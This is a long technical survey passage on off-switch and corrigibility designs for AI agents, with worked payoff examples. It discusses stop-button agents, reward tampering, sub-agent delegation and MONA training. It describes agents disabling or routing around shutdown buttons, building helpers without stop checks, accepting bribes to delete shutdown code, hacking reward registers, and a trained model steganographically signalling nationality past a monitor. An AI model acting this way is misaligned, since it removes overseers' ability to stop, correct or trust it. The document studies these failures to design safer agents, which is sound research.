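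The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it, and that neither its beliefs nor its utility depends on whether it has changed itself. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as moving to a faster program that picks equally good actions.

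Realism in this sense helps preserve a counterfactual planner's rule for choosing actions, but it doesn't protect the off switch. Suppose the planning world includes the agent's own code and predicts what any new code would do. The agent then has a reason to reject code that would do badly in that world, such as a factual planner's. But the stop check does nothing in the planning world, so a version without it does just as well there, and deleting it is harmless by the theorem's standard.

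An agent's tendency to preserve its utility function can also do harm. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want would rather modify itself to stop learning.

### Damage to the agent's own computer

Holtman's planners are closer to the ignorant agent. In a planning world, the best policy supplies every later action directly, without a computer having to work it out. The model may accurately represent the agent's real computer, but the actions continue even if the modeled computer is destroyed.

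Suppose the warehouse agent can take the cooling fan out of its own computer and use it to mend a conveyor belt. This earns 20 points at step 1, but the computer burns out before step 2. In the planning world, the agent keeps running and earns 10 points in each of the other three steps, so taking the fan is worth 50 points, more than the 45 from investing. In reality, the agent earns only the first 20 points because it stops running when the computer burns out.

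If the robot burns out its computer, it at least stops. Partial damage could be worse, because the interlocks are software running on the same computer. Holtman points out that factual planners can also have this flaw. It comes from leaving the computer out of the model of how later actions are chosen, not from what the designer removed from the planning world to protect the button.

The agent might also have an incentive to break into its computer. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the computer's input registers, which are memory cells, and the agent's reward is whatever number is there. The agent can raise that number by making more paperclips, altering the sensor, or altering the computer to put a huge number in the registers. As with the input terminal, a small chance of a huge number outweighs any number of paperclips the agent could make. The agent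 is also mostly indifferent to the hardware between its input and output registers, so it might push that hardware aside to reach the registers.

The utility ceiling on his stop-button agent would catch this, because it halts an agent that predicts an enormous score. But Holtman wants the agent to lose interest in tampering, so he starts by capping the reward. At each step, the agent gets the paperclip count or M, whichever is lower, where M is a high estimate of what it could honestly make, say 5,000. No plan can then be worth more than

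B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, B is 50,000. Tampering still uses resources that could have made paperclips, so the cap alone is sometimes enough.

He then adds alarm sensors around the computer and the paperclip counter, and a penalty of β × B for every time step in which they detect an intruder. Suppose a tampering plan has a 99% chance of going undetected. With β at 200, the expected penalty is 1% of 200B, or 2B. The plan can gain at most B, so the agent expects to lose at least B overall.

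How well this works depends on how good the agent is at avoiding the alarm.

| Chance of detection | Average penalty at β = 200 | Most the plan can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2B | −B |
| 0.5% | B | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.2B | 0.8B |

In the last row, the agent may gain by tampering, unless honest work already earns more than 0.8B. A designer could raise β to 2,000, but Holtman warns that a very high penalty would give the agent a reason to build defences around the computer against every remote chance of an intrusion, which is wasteful and might endanger bystanders.

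His alternative is a trap, or honeypot. The designer puts a button in a third alarmed area and gives the agent a reward larger than B for pressing it. The penalty for a detected break-in there is larger than that reward but smaller than the penalties elsewhere. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors will use it on the honeypot first. When it presses the button, an interlock shuts it down. The planning world leaves out this interlock, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand. Overseers can also check the agent's predictions for plans likely to involve a break-in and step in before the agent carries them out.

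If the planning world is a readable list of objects, the designer can add a strong barrier around the computer to that list instead of building a real one. All of these measures depend on an accurate predictor. If the agent wrongly predicts that a plan will leave its computer intact, the penalty will not deter it, and it may wreck the computer by mistake.

An alarm can protect the stop check from an agent that would have to break into its computer to remove the check. In the four-step example, a cap of 15 points per step makes B 60 points, so setting β to 200 gives a penalty of 12,000 points. Even a 1% chance of detection then lowers the agent's score by 120 points on average, which is more than it could gain from any rewrite. But a robot whose job includes maintaining its own software has permission to change it, so its updates would not set off the alarm.

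### Replacing the controller

Suppose the agent has permission to rewrite itself. At step 1 it can choose Replace, which installs a new controller while the agent keeps working. The new controller is faster and earns 12 points in each later step instead of 10, but it has no stop check. The figures below extend the four-step example and do not come from a published paper.

| Agent | Work | Disable | Invest | Replace | Replace with no gain in speed |
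|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | 25 | 30 | 22.5 | 46 | 40 |
| False-belief agent | 40 | 30 | 45 | 46 | 40 |
| Counterfactual planner | 40 | 30 | 45 | 46 | 40 |
| Path-specific agent | 25 | 15 | 22.5 | 28 | 25 |

All four agents choose Replace. The factual planner knows that nobody will be able to stop the new controller, so it expects 10 points now and 36 later. The false-belief agent and the counterfactual planner expect the same total because they plan as if nothing will stop them. The path-specific agent still plans with a one-in-two chance of being stopped, so it counts only half of the 36 points, but it still expects more than it would get by working.

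The last column, where the new controller is no faster than the old one, shows why the agents choose Replace. The factual planner still installs the new controller, because escaping the button is worth at least 10 points more than anything else it could do. For the other three agents, Replace and Work are then worth the same. They neither gain nor lose by escaping the button, so a small gain in speed is enough to make them choose Replace, just as a small gain was enough for the agent that programmed construction machines.

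The path-specific agent behaves this well only if the designer defines the delicate state to include everything from the button press to the halt. If it includes only whether people press the button, the agent takes into account that a press has no effect on the new controller. Replace is then worth 46 points, or 40 with no gain in speed, while working is worth 25, so the agent has the same motive to escape as the factual planner.

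Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the car factory using an agent with a balancing term and found the same sensitivity to small differences in payoff. At step 3, the agent could press its own button or permanently disable it, and either action multiplied that step's car production by a set factor. At a factor of 0.99, the agent left the button alone. At 1.00 it was indifferent, and at 1.01 it pressed or disabled the button. Holtman advises making sure that interfering with the button always uses substantial resources. He also defines an agent that, among equally good actions, prefers one that leaves its reward function unchanged. A similar rule would deal with the last column of the table, but not with a controller that is even slightly faster.

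Some designs from the previous section refuse Replace because their calculations give value to a successful stop. Wentworth and Lorell's stop planner would veto the new controller, and tailcalled's agent would lose 100 points by installing it. Hudson's extended goal would penalise installing it if the designer had listed that action as a way of creating an agent that resists updates.

### An agent that guards its shutdown code

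The car-factory agent protects one part of its shutdown mechanism without any such addition. Soares and colleagues found that an agent with a balancing term has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman argues that this was partly because their model kept the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. He puts the reward function inside the simulated world and lets the agent predict what it would do with a different reward function, which makes the agent realistic in the 2016 paper's sense.

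Holtman's balancing term also subtracts a slightly different amount. The version Soares and colleagues analysed subtracts the shutdown utility that the agent can expect to earn after a button press, given what it has done. If the agent has deleted its shutdown code, it expects to earn less, but the subtraction shrinks by the same amount, so the agent is no worse off. Holtman's version subtracts what an agent with its shutdown goal intact would earn from that point. An agent that has lost its shutdown code earns less than this, so it ends up worse off.

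We can apply this to Replace. Suppose halting properly is worth 10 points of shutdown utility and carrying on is worth nothing. The new controller brings 46 points if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the agent gets 46 + 0 − 10, or 36. The average is 41, so the agent invests instead, which brings 45 points, and keeps its stop check. Under the older balancing term, Replace would be worth 46 points whether or not anybody presses the button.

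The protection weakens as presses become rarer. At a press probability of 1 in 20, the agent loses half a point on average without the stop check but gains 1 point from the new controller, so it installs the controller.

In the simulations, the agent could change how many points it would get for each petrol car it built after a press. It was indifferent to raising this number from −2 to 0.5, since it would still build electric cars for 1 point each. It refused to raise the number to 1 or more, because its later self might then keep building petrol cars.

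But the same agent disabled its button to make 1% more cars. It protects the code that responds to a press, but not the button itself. Holtman suggests moving more of the mechanism into the code. A remote centre would regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press. The agent would then also protect the code that checks the signature. To get round this check, it would have to forge the signature or attack the centre, and designers can make both very difficult.

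The agent will delete even the guarded code for a large enough bribe. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete its balancing term. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then lobbies to postpone the button press. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, after which the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2 points, so the penalty increases the required bribe by 5,000 cars.

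A large penalty also makes the agent easier to extort. If someone threatens to alter its reward function unless it hands over two cars, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that they mean it makes the expected loss from refusing 10 points. The cars are worth only 4 points, so the agent would hand them over. As with the alarms, the agent might also use a lot of resources to protect itself against unlikely dangers such as meteorites.

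Holtman's proof that the agent is corrigible assumes a world in which the agent's best action never changes its reward function. That is a reasonable way to show that the balancing term works, but the proof doesn't cover cases where someone offers the agent a sufficiently attractive upgrade.

### Foreseeing a change of goal

Overseers want the agent to keep its rule for choosing actions but to let them change its goal. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives the agent a container reward function that should never change. The container holds a payload reward function, which people can replace. The agent protects the container and pursues the current payload as though the payload will never change.

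Whether an agent resists a new payload depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows this with agents that judge every future by their present reward function, an idea it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. One version expects its later selves to pursue whatever reward function they have by then. Another plans as if its present self will choose all its later actions.

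A small grid illustrates the difference. An agent on the grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward function that rewards rocks. The function is corrected when the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
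|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximises whatever reward it receives | Steps on the tiles until both objects pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Judges by its present function and ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

The second agent keeps the mistaken goal because it foresees that its later self would stop collecting rocks after a correction. The third agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its goal. Holtman's input-terminal agent is of this third type.

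Both results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first condition can fail if others can inspect the agent, since it might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

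Designers can build an agent that foresees changes to its reward function or one that ignores them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. An agent that ignores changes will not resist a correction, but it has no reason to prevent a fault from corrupting its reward function. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may produce agents that foresee changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may produce agents that ignore them.

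A third approach lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, so it can't gain by influencing their real choice. This avoids some over-investment, because the agent can prepare for several possible goals. But Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a real update that people would not have made if it had followed the safe policy. That would be a serious fault in an off switch, because overseers often want to stop an agent because of something it has done.

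### A default that moves with the agent

A path-specific agent also has later selves to consider. At each step, it recalculates how the delicate state would develop from the present situation under the default action. If one of its own actions has changed the delicate state, the agent will plan from a different forecast than before.

Suppose the four-step example has an extra step at the start, in which the agent can do a quiet job for 10 points or a noisy one for 11. The noisy job shakes the button's wire loose as a side effect. Because the quiet job is the default, the agent assumes beforehand that the button will keep working and that people will stop it half the time, whichever job it does. On that assumption, working at the next step is worth 25 points and investing is worth 22.5, so it should work. But after the noisy job, the agent's new forecast starts with the wire loose, so it expects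 to run to the end. Investing is now worth 45 points and working 40, so the agent prefers to invest, contrary to its judgment before the job.

Under the formula that Farquhar and colleagues give, the earlier self would do nothing about the disagreement because it never foresees it. The formula holds the delicate state to its default course throughout, including in what the later self observes, so the agent expects its later self to find a working button and go on working. It scores the noisy job at 36 (11 + 25) and the quiet one at 35, and therefore takes the noisy job. It has no reason to rewrite its rule, but the button is broken and the agent will now exploit that.

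The result changes if a designer makes the agent predict what its later self will really do.

| Plan | Score if the agent foresees its later choice |
|---|---|
| Quiet job, then work | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Noisy job, then invest | 11 + 22.5 = 33.5 |
| Noisy job, with a rewrite that forces the later self to work | 11 + 25 = 36 |

If the agent can't rewrite itself, it now prefers the quiet job and the button survives, but only because the agent disapproves of what it would do after taking the noisy job. If the agent can rewrite itself, it takes the noisy job and installs a rule that keeps planning as if the button worked. This version of the design therefore isn't reflectively stable, because the agent would replace its own rule to gain a single point.

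A designer could end the disagreement by forecasting the delicate state at the start and never updating the forecast, but the agent would then be unable to adapt. After an accidental push, the ice-cream agent would go on treating the short path as blocked even with nobody standing on it. Farquhar and colleagues blame this kind of fixed starting point for the poor long-run results of the earlier remedy that moved recommenders between environments. A designer who lets the agent update its forecast can still avoid giving it a reason to rewrite its rule, by keeping its predictions about its later self inside the same altered calculation. However, the agent would then accept any damage it has already done to the button as its new starting point.

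## Testing the designs when the agent builds or instructs other agents

A warehouse robot may halt as soon as someone presses its shutdown button, while an ordering program it created keeps buying stock. Whether that program also stops depends on how the robot set it up. Locking the robot out of its own code doesn't solve this, because, as Holtman points out, an agent that cannot modify its own computer may still build a second agent that reasons better than it does. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, mentions a simpler route, in which an agent copies itself and keeps influencing the world through the copy after its own shutdown.

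### What a stop check costs the builder

Suppose the agent in the four-step example spends step 1 building a helper, and the agent and the helper then each earn 10 points per step in steps 2 to 4, for a total of 60. A stop check slows the helper down, so it earns 25 points over those steps instead of 30. The overseers still press the button half the time, and a press always stops the main agent.

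| Agent | Helper with no stop check | Helper that obeys the button | Best option without a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | 45 | 27.5 | 30 |
| Agent that believes every button is dead | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Agent that believes only its own button is dead | 60 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Agent with a balancing term | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Holtman's stop-button agent | 60 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Path-specific agent | 30 | 27.5 | 25 |

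Every agent in the table builds the helper with no stop check, though for different reasons. The factual planner does so because the helper will then keep earning after a press. The agent with a balancing term plans as if nobody will press the button, so it counts a stop check only as a loss of 5 points. Holtman compares this kind of planning to a project team that lists cancellation as a risk and then declares it out of scope. Such a team has no reason to lobby for the project, but also none to hire contractors on terms that would let the company cancel.

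The path-specific agent comes closest to building the obedient helper, with a gap of 2.5 points when the designer treats the halting of the whole system, including the helper, as delicate. If the designer treats only the main agent's halting as delicate, the two figures become 45 and 27.5, the same as the factual planner's.

The stop-button agent may also disable the button to keep its helpers running. Holtman's planning world leaves out what a press does to the agent itself, but helpers are part of the environment, so a press still stops them in that world. Suppose the overseers give the agent two obedient helpers that are already running, each able to earn 25 points. Disabling the button is then worth 80 points (30 from the agent and 50 from the helpers), while investing is worth 70 (45 from the agent and 25 from the helpers). The agent therefore disables the button, which it would have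 ignored if it had worked alone. The conveyor belts wired to the button had the same effect.

A designer can avoid this by having the helpers take stop orders only from the main agent. In the planning world the agent never halts and so never sends the order, which makes the button irrelevant to its score again. However, in the basic design the real agent does nothing in "stop" mode, so it would never send the order and the helpers would keep running. The designer therefore has to write a shutdown routine that sends it. Helpers should also stop when they lose contact with the main agent, in case it crashes before running the routine.

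### Production lines that stop and lines that don't

In 2019, Holtman simulated delegation in the car factory. At the third time step, the agent can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes 10 petrol cars per step. One kind of sub-agent stops its line one step after the main agent sends a stop signal. The other kind can't process signals, so it keeps making petrol cars. Both cost the same to build. A petrol car earns 2 points before people press the button and loses 2 points afterwards, so an unstoppable line goes from earning 20 points per step to losing 20.

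| Agent | Line it builds | When it sends the stop signal | Lobbying over the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Just before the press | Lobbies to delay the press |
| Balancing term | Indifferent between the two | After the press, if the line can stop | None |
| Balancing term and a preservation penalty | Stoppable | After the press | None |
| Balancing term reduced to 90% | Stoppable | After the press | Lobbies in two steps |

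The uncorrected agent chooses the stoppable line because it foresees the press and doesn't want to lose 20 points per step afterwards. The factual planner in the helper example chose differently because its helper's output still counted in its favour after a press. So an agent that foresees a shutdown may build stoppable helpers or unstoppable ones, depending on what it expects to value afterwards.

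The uncorrected agent also stops its line in time. Both agents with a full balancing term wait for the button press before signaling the line to stop, because until then they plan as if nothing will change. The signal takes one step to take effect, so the line makes 10 more unwanted cars.

Holtman's penalty subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent with the post-press goal, starting from the current state of the factory, would expect to earn less than 5 points in total. After a press, the main line can earn 10 points per step from electric cars. An unstoppable petrol line would turn that into a loss of 10 per step, so the penalty applies, whereas a stoppable line loses 20 points only once. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so the agent has no reason to lobby.

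But the penalty is based on earnings, so a small unstoppable line can pass the test. If the line made 4 petrol cars per step, it would lose 8 points and leave the factory with 2. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.9, three such steps are worth 5.42 points. The agent would be free to build that line without a stop function.

The version with the reduced balancing term prefers the stoppable line for a different reason. The term compensates for only nine-tenths of what a press changes, so some of the loss after the press affects the agent's earlier decisions. That is enough to make the agent avoid the unstoppable line, but it also gives it a small reason to delay the press. In the simulation, the agent lobbies twice, and the press comes after its eighth action instead of its sixth. I would not call this a repair, since any setting that leaves the agent caring about losses after a press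 also tends to make it care about the press itself.

None of the four agents has a reason to make a sub-agent stoppable if that sub-agent builds only petrol engines, because the goal that applies after the button press counts only finished cars. One of the remedies Holtman suggests relies on the main agent being unsure what it will need later, which should make it prefer sub-agents it can redirect. His proof of corrigibility assumes that this preference will be strong enough. But even if the main agent can redirect a sub-agent, the overseers may not be able to stop it.

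He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. In the helper example, the agent with a balancing term would choose the component with a stop function if it saved more than 5 points, but the stop-button agent would do so only if it saved more than 17.5 points. This remedy has the advantage of not changing the agent.

A third suggestion is to penalise the agent for any unstoppable sub-agent it creates, which requires a definition of "sub-agent" without loopholes. Holtman imagines a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. Once someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether the agent should disband the club or stop the members from continuing with their own money. He proposes property rights as a starting point for deciding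 which processes the agent must stop.

The utility ceiling in Holtman's 2021 design offers partial protection because the projected score includes a helper's contribution. Suppose the ceiling is 100 points. If the agent expects a planned helper to raise its total to 150, the interlock halts the agent before it finishes building. If the agent expects 60, builds the helper, and then discovers that the total could reach 150, the interlock halts the main agent but the helper keeps running. If the projected total stays at 60, a harmful helper never triggers the interlock. Holtman expects such helpers to lack interlocks of their own, because adding them would not raise the score in the planning world. In 2021 he described the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent as unsolved.

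### Giving a successful stop its own value

Causal indifference handles the helper better because its score includes a case in which people ask the agent to stop. Carey and Everitt write that score as

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S is −k if the agent or any sub-agent fails to shut down, and 0 otherwise. The helper with no stop check scores 60 − k, and the obedient one scores 55. Any k above 5 is therefore enough to make the agent build the obedient helper. The probability of a press doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds however rare presses are. Hudson's penalty for creating agents that resist updates works on a similar principle.

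Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts obedience and the switch above the task in a fixed ranking. He begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It covers a class of situations with three features:

- Switching off leads to a reward of zero forever.
- The agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward.
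- Some catastrophes earn a positive reward, because the designers' reward function fails to recognise them.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements throughout this class. An agent that can earn more than zero reward resists being switched off, and one that can rewire its reward does so. If the agent must go through a catastrophe to get the highest reward, it does.

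The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Fixing the reward for switching off at zero rules out a balancing term. Nayebi's own solution adds its five utilities into one weighted total, so the result can't mean that maximising a single number is always unsafe. The one-round game in which he proves his first theorem has no rewiring action. The result is better read as a warning about ordinary task rewards than as a proof that designers must keep rewards separate.

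His five utilities, from highest to lowest weight, are:

1. Deference, which gives 1 point for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching off unasked.
2. Switch access, which penalises any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which gives 1 point if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
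5. The task itself, with a limit on how much it can be worth.

The weights must be far enough apart that lower utilities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 point, and any irreversible action incurs the full caution penalty of 1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 14 points of deference. It can gain at most 8 from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from the task, or 13 altogether, so it always waits.

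An agent that waits for approval before every action will not surprise its overseers, but they have to review everything it does. The proof also assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so it doesn't cover cases where people approve an action that breaks the switch by accident.

### Agents that inherit their values

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and can create other agents with a "spawn" action. His theorem bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it learns the five utilities imperfectly and plans imperfectly. New agents are safe because Nayebi defines "spawn" to copy the five utilities into them.

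A designer could sensibly impose that rule, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent would choose to follow it. As with Hudson's extension, the agent might also evade the rule by writing ordinary software or hiring an outside company to act for it.

The bound is also weak over long periods. The direct version of the proof requires a discount factor below 1/2, and below 1/3 in some cases. With a factor of 0.3, going from one round to ten multiplies the bound by more than 72,000, so the bound is informative only if the learning and planning errors are extremely small. At that discount factor, even the factual planner in the four-step example does not disable its button, because working is worth about 12.1 points and disabling the button about 4.2. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of the rewards.

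Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that attackers have altered, will ever violate these requirements. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves if and only if some computer program eventually finishes, which no general procedure can determine for every program. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi doubts that people will limit themselves to kinds of agent they can fully verify. Restricting helpers seems more realistic, because a designer can allow an agent to start only programs on an approved list.

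### When a shutdown order helps the overseers

An agent that obeys perfectly can still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves every action, including one worth −2 when switching off would be worth −1. Carey and Everitt therefore define three conditions that together guarantee that the overseers can expect a result no worse than a neutral level of zero:

- Obedience: the agent and all its sub-agents shut down whenever the overseers ask.
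- Vigilance: the overseers ask whenever the information they have implies that shutdown would be better for them than carrying on.
- Caution: shutting down would leave the overseers no worse off, on average, than the neutral level.

The proof has two cases. When shutdown is better, vigilant overseers request it and the agent shuts down. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution means that always shutting down has a value of at least zero.

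Delegation can break any of the three conditions. Suppose a helper is equally likely to do its job, worth 4 points to the overseers, or to cause damage, worth −10. Stopping everything is normally worth 0.

| Situation | When vigilant overseers ask for shutdown | Average value to them |
|---|---|---|
| They can see the damage, and everything stops | When there is damage | 2 |
| They can see the damage, but the helper ignores them | When there is damage | −3 |
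| They cannot see what the helper is doing, but everything stops | Always | 0 |
| They can see the damage and everything stops, but stopping loses them 6 points | When there is damage | −1 |

The last row describes an agent that has made itself indispensable, perhaps by having its helpers take over a hospital's supply orders. The agent obeys every request but still leaves its overseers worse off than if they had never switched it on. Putting a stop check in each helper would not prevent this. The third row shows that overseers who can't see what a helper is doing may be safe only if they never let the helper work.

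Another question is who decides when a helper should stop. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet shuts down whenever that is best for the user. It gets the right result by working out what the user values, but it fails a user who wants it to obey. A main agent that forwards only the stop orders it considers wise would have the same fault, even if its judgement had been good so far.

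Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to all three conditions. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by what the overseers value, and that a designer who could fully specify those values would have little need for an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as keeping people vigilant by having AI advisers debate the agent's plans, and favouring small or reversible effects as a form of caution. But their guarantee holds only if vigilance is certain, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

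### Passing on a false belief

An AI's false belief about an off switch doesn't automatically pass to the agents it builds. A copy of the same trained model starts with the belief, but someone has to instill it again in a different model. The AI building the new agent has no particular reason to do that, since it takes the claim to be an ordinary fact, and merely mentioning the claim to the new agent would be a weak way to instill it.

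A false belief that one particular stop button doesn't work is easier to make plausible than a broader one, but it doesn't cover the button on a new helper. An agent that believes only its own button doesn't work values an obedient helper at 42.5 points and a helper with no stop check at 60, so it has a strong reason to build a helper that nobody can stop, even though it leaves its own button alone.

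Helpers also give the agent that made them more ways to learn the truth. In the earlier example, three strong, independent pieces of evidence overturned a one-in-a-million belief, and three helpers could supply them by each reporting a different successful button test. If each of 20 helpers has a 1 in 10 chance of seeing such a test, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. A designer could filter what the helpers tell the agent, but the filter would have to remove every report that another helper has stopped, and the agent needs those reports to do its job.

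An as-if agent can receive all of these reports safely, because they don't change how it ranks its actions. It may even prefer helpers that plan as it does. A helper that planned factually might spend a step disabling its own button, which an agent with a balancing term would count as a waste. The agent therefore has a reason to build helpers that disregard the button as it does, but it still has no reason to give them the code that makes them stop.

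## Applying the designs to trained neural networks

Most of the designs so far work only if a designer can edit one part of the agent. Holtman deletes an arrow from the planning world and leaves the predictor alone. A path-specific objective needs a separate forecast of the delicate state. A language-model agent has no such parts, because training adjusts billions of numbers together, and the same numbers produce the model's predictions, its aims and its next action. Nobody knows which numbers to change so that the agent still knows about its off switch but stops planning around it.

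A designer could restore the separation by writing ordinary code around the model. In the four-step example, the code would query the model for what each action would earn if nobody pressed the button, receive estimates of 40, 30 and 45, and choose to invest. But the model would still suggest the actions and estimate their results, so any aims it had could affect both. Most current agents also let the model choose its next step directly.

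Designers do control what the training reward depends on. This reward is the number that determines which behaviour training makes more likely. The recommender simulation, for example, ranked networks by a path-specific score. Hudson's method also needs only a reward calculated as though the agent had refused every update, not a separate model to edit.

### What a training reward leaves open

If no path runs from the agent's action through the button to the reward, training never reinforces an attack on the button for its effects. The trained model might still have a reason to attack it, because the path rule describes an agent that maximises the reward in the diagram, and the network may have learned a different aim that led to the same behaviour in training.

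*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a theorem about a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to states it never saw in training, including one it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards for the shutdown state and the repeatable state produces another function that fits the training equally well, because neither state came up there. Under the swapped function, an agent that cares enough about the future keeps running.

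For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that a state the agent can revisit at every step is worth ten times its reward. If shutting down gives a reward of 20 once and the other state gives 1 per visit, shutdown is worth 20 and the other state 10, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the other state 200, so the agent keeps running. But a swap doesn't always turn an agent that keeps running into one that shuts down. With rewards of 5 and 1, the agent keeps running either way. So if every reward function that fits the training is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown, and this becomes more likely with more repeatable states.

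Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that language models learn general concepts, so a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests will probably honour similar ones in new settings. This is a good objection to the theorem's probabilities, but it leaves a gap between the design and the trained model, because the model's safety would then depend on how it generalises, which a diagram of the reward doesn't show.

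### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA*, the method that trains agents to look only one step ahead, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, and its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows from it. MONA reinforces each action only for

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

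An agent that disables its off switch gives up something now for a later gain. MONA stops training from reinforcing such plans unless the overseer approves of the first step. In the four-step example, suppose the overseer expects working to bring another 15 points later and investing to bring 22.5, and sees no use in disabling the button.

| How the overseer sets r_A | Work | Disable | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
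| Judges whether the step looks useful | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Lets a fixed copy of the agent finish the run and counts its later points | 25 | 30 | 22.5 |

In the first row, the agent earns no approval for fiddling with a wire if the overseer can see no reason for it, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise sabotage. In the second row, approval depends on real outcomes, so the agent again has the factual planner's motive.

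The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well even though its code failed a better set of hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

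In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not catch. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. The MONA model reached about the best accuracy possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, only the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply.

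In one experiment in this environment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the ordinary model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its wording. The researchers think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment. If so, a designer who sets the reward correctly may still get behaviour that comes from earlier training.

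The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Using data released with the original work, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

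MONA scores lower in the first two environments mostly because it prevents cheating. A more serious drawback is that training no longer discovers good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers think MONA would have had difficulty finding AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect.

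Designers can reduce this drawback by counting a few later steps, but that also makes cheating more likely. They can't avoid it by basing approval on results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decision, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model.

Heath tested a source of approval that needs fewer resources, a pair of classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, since the trials used at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that the classifiers are safe to use for oversight, because an agent that fails at most of what it tries will also rarely manage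 to block a camera and push in two boxes.

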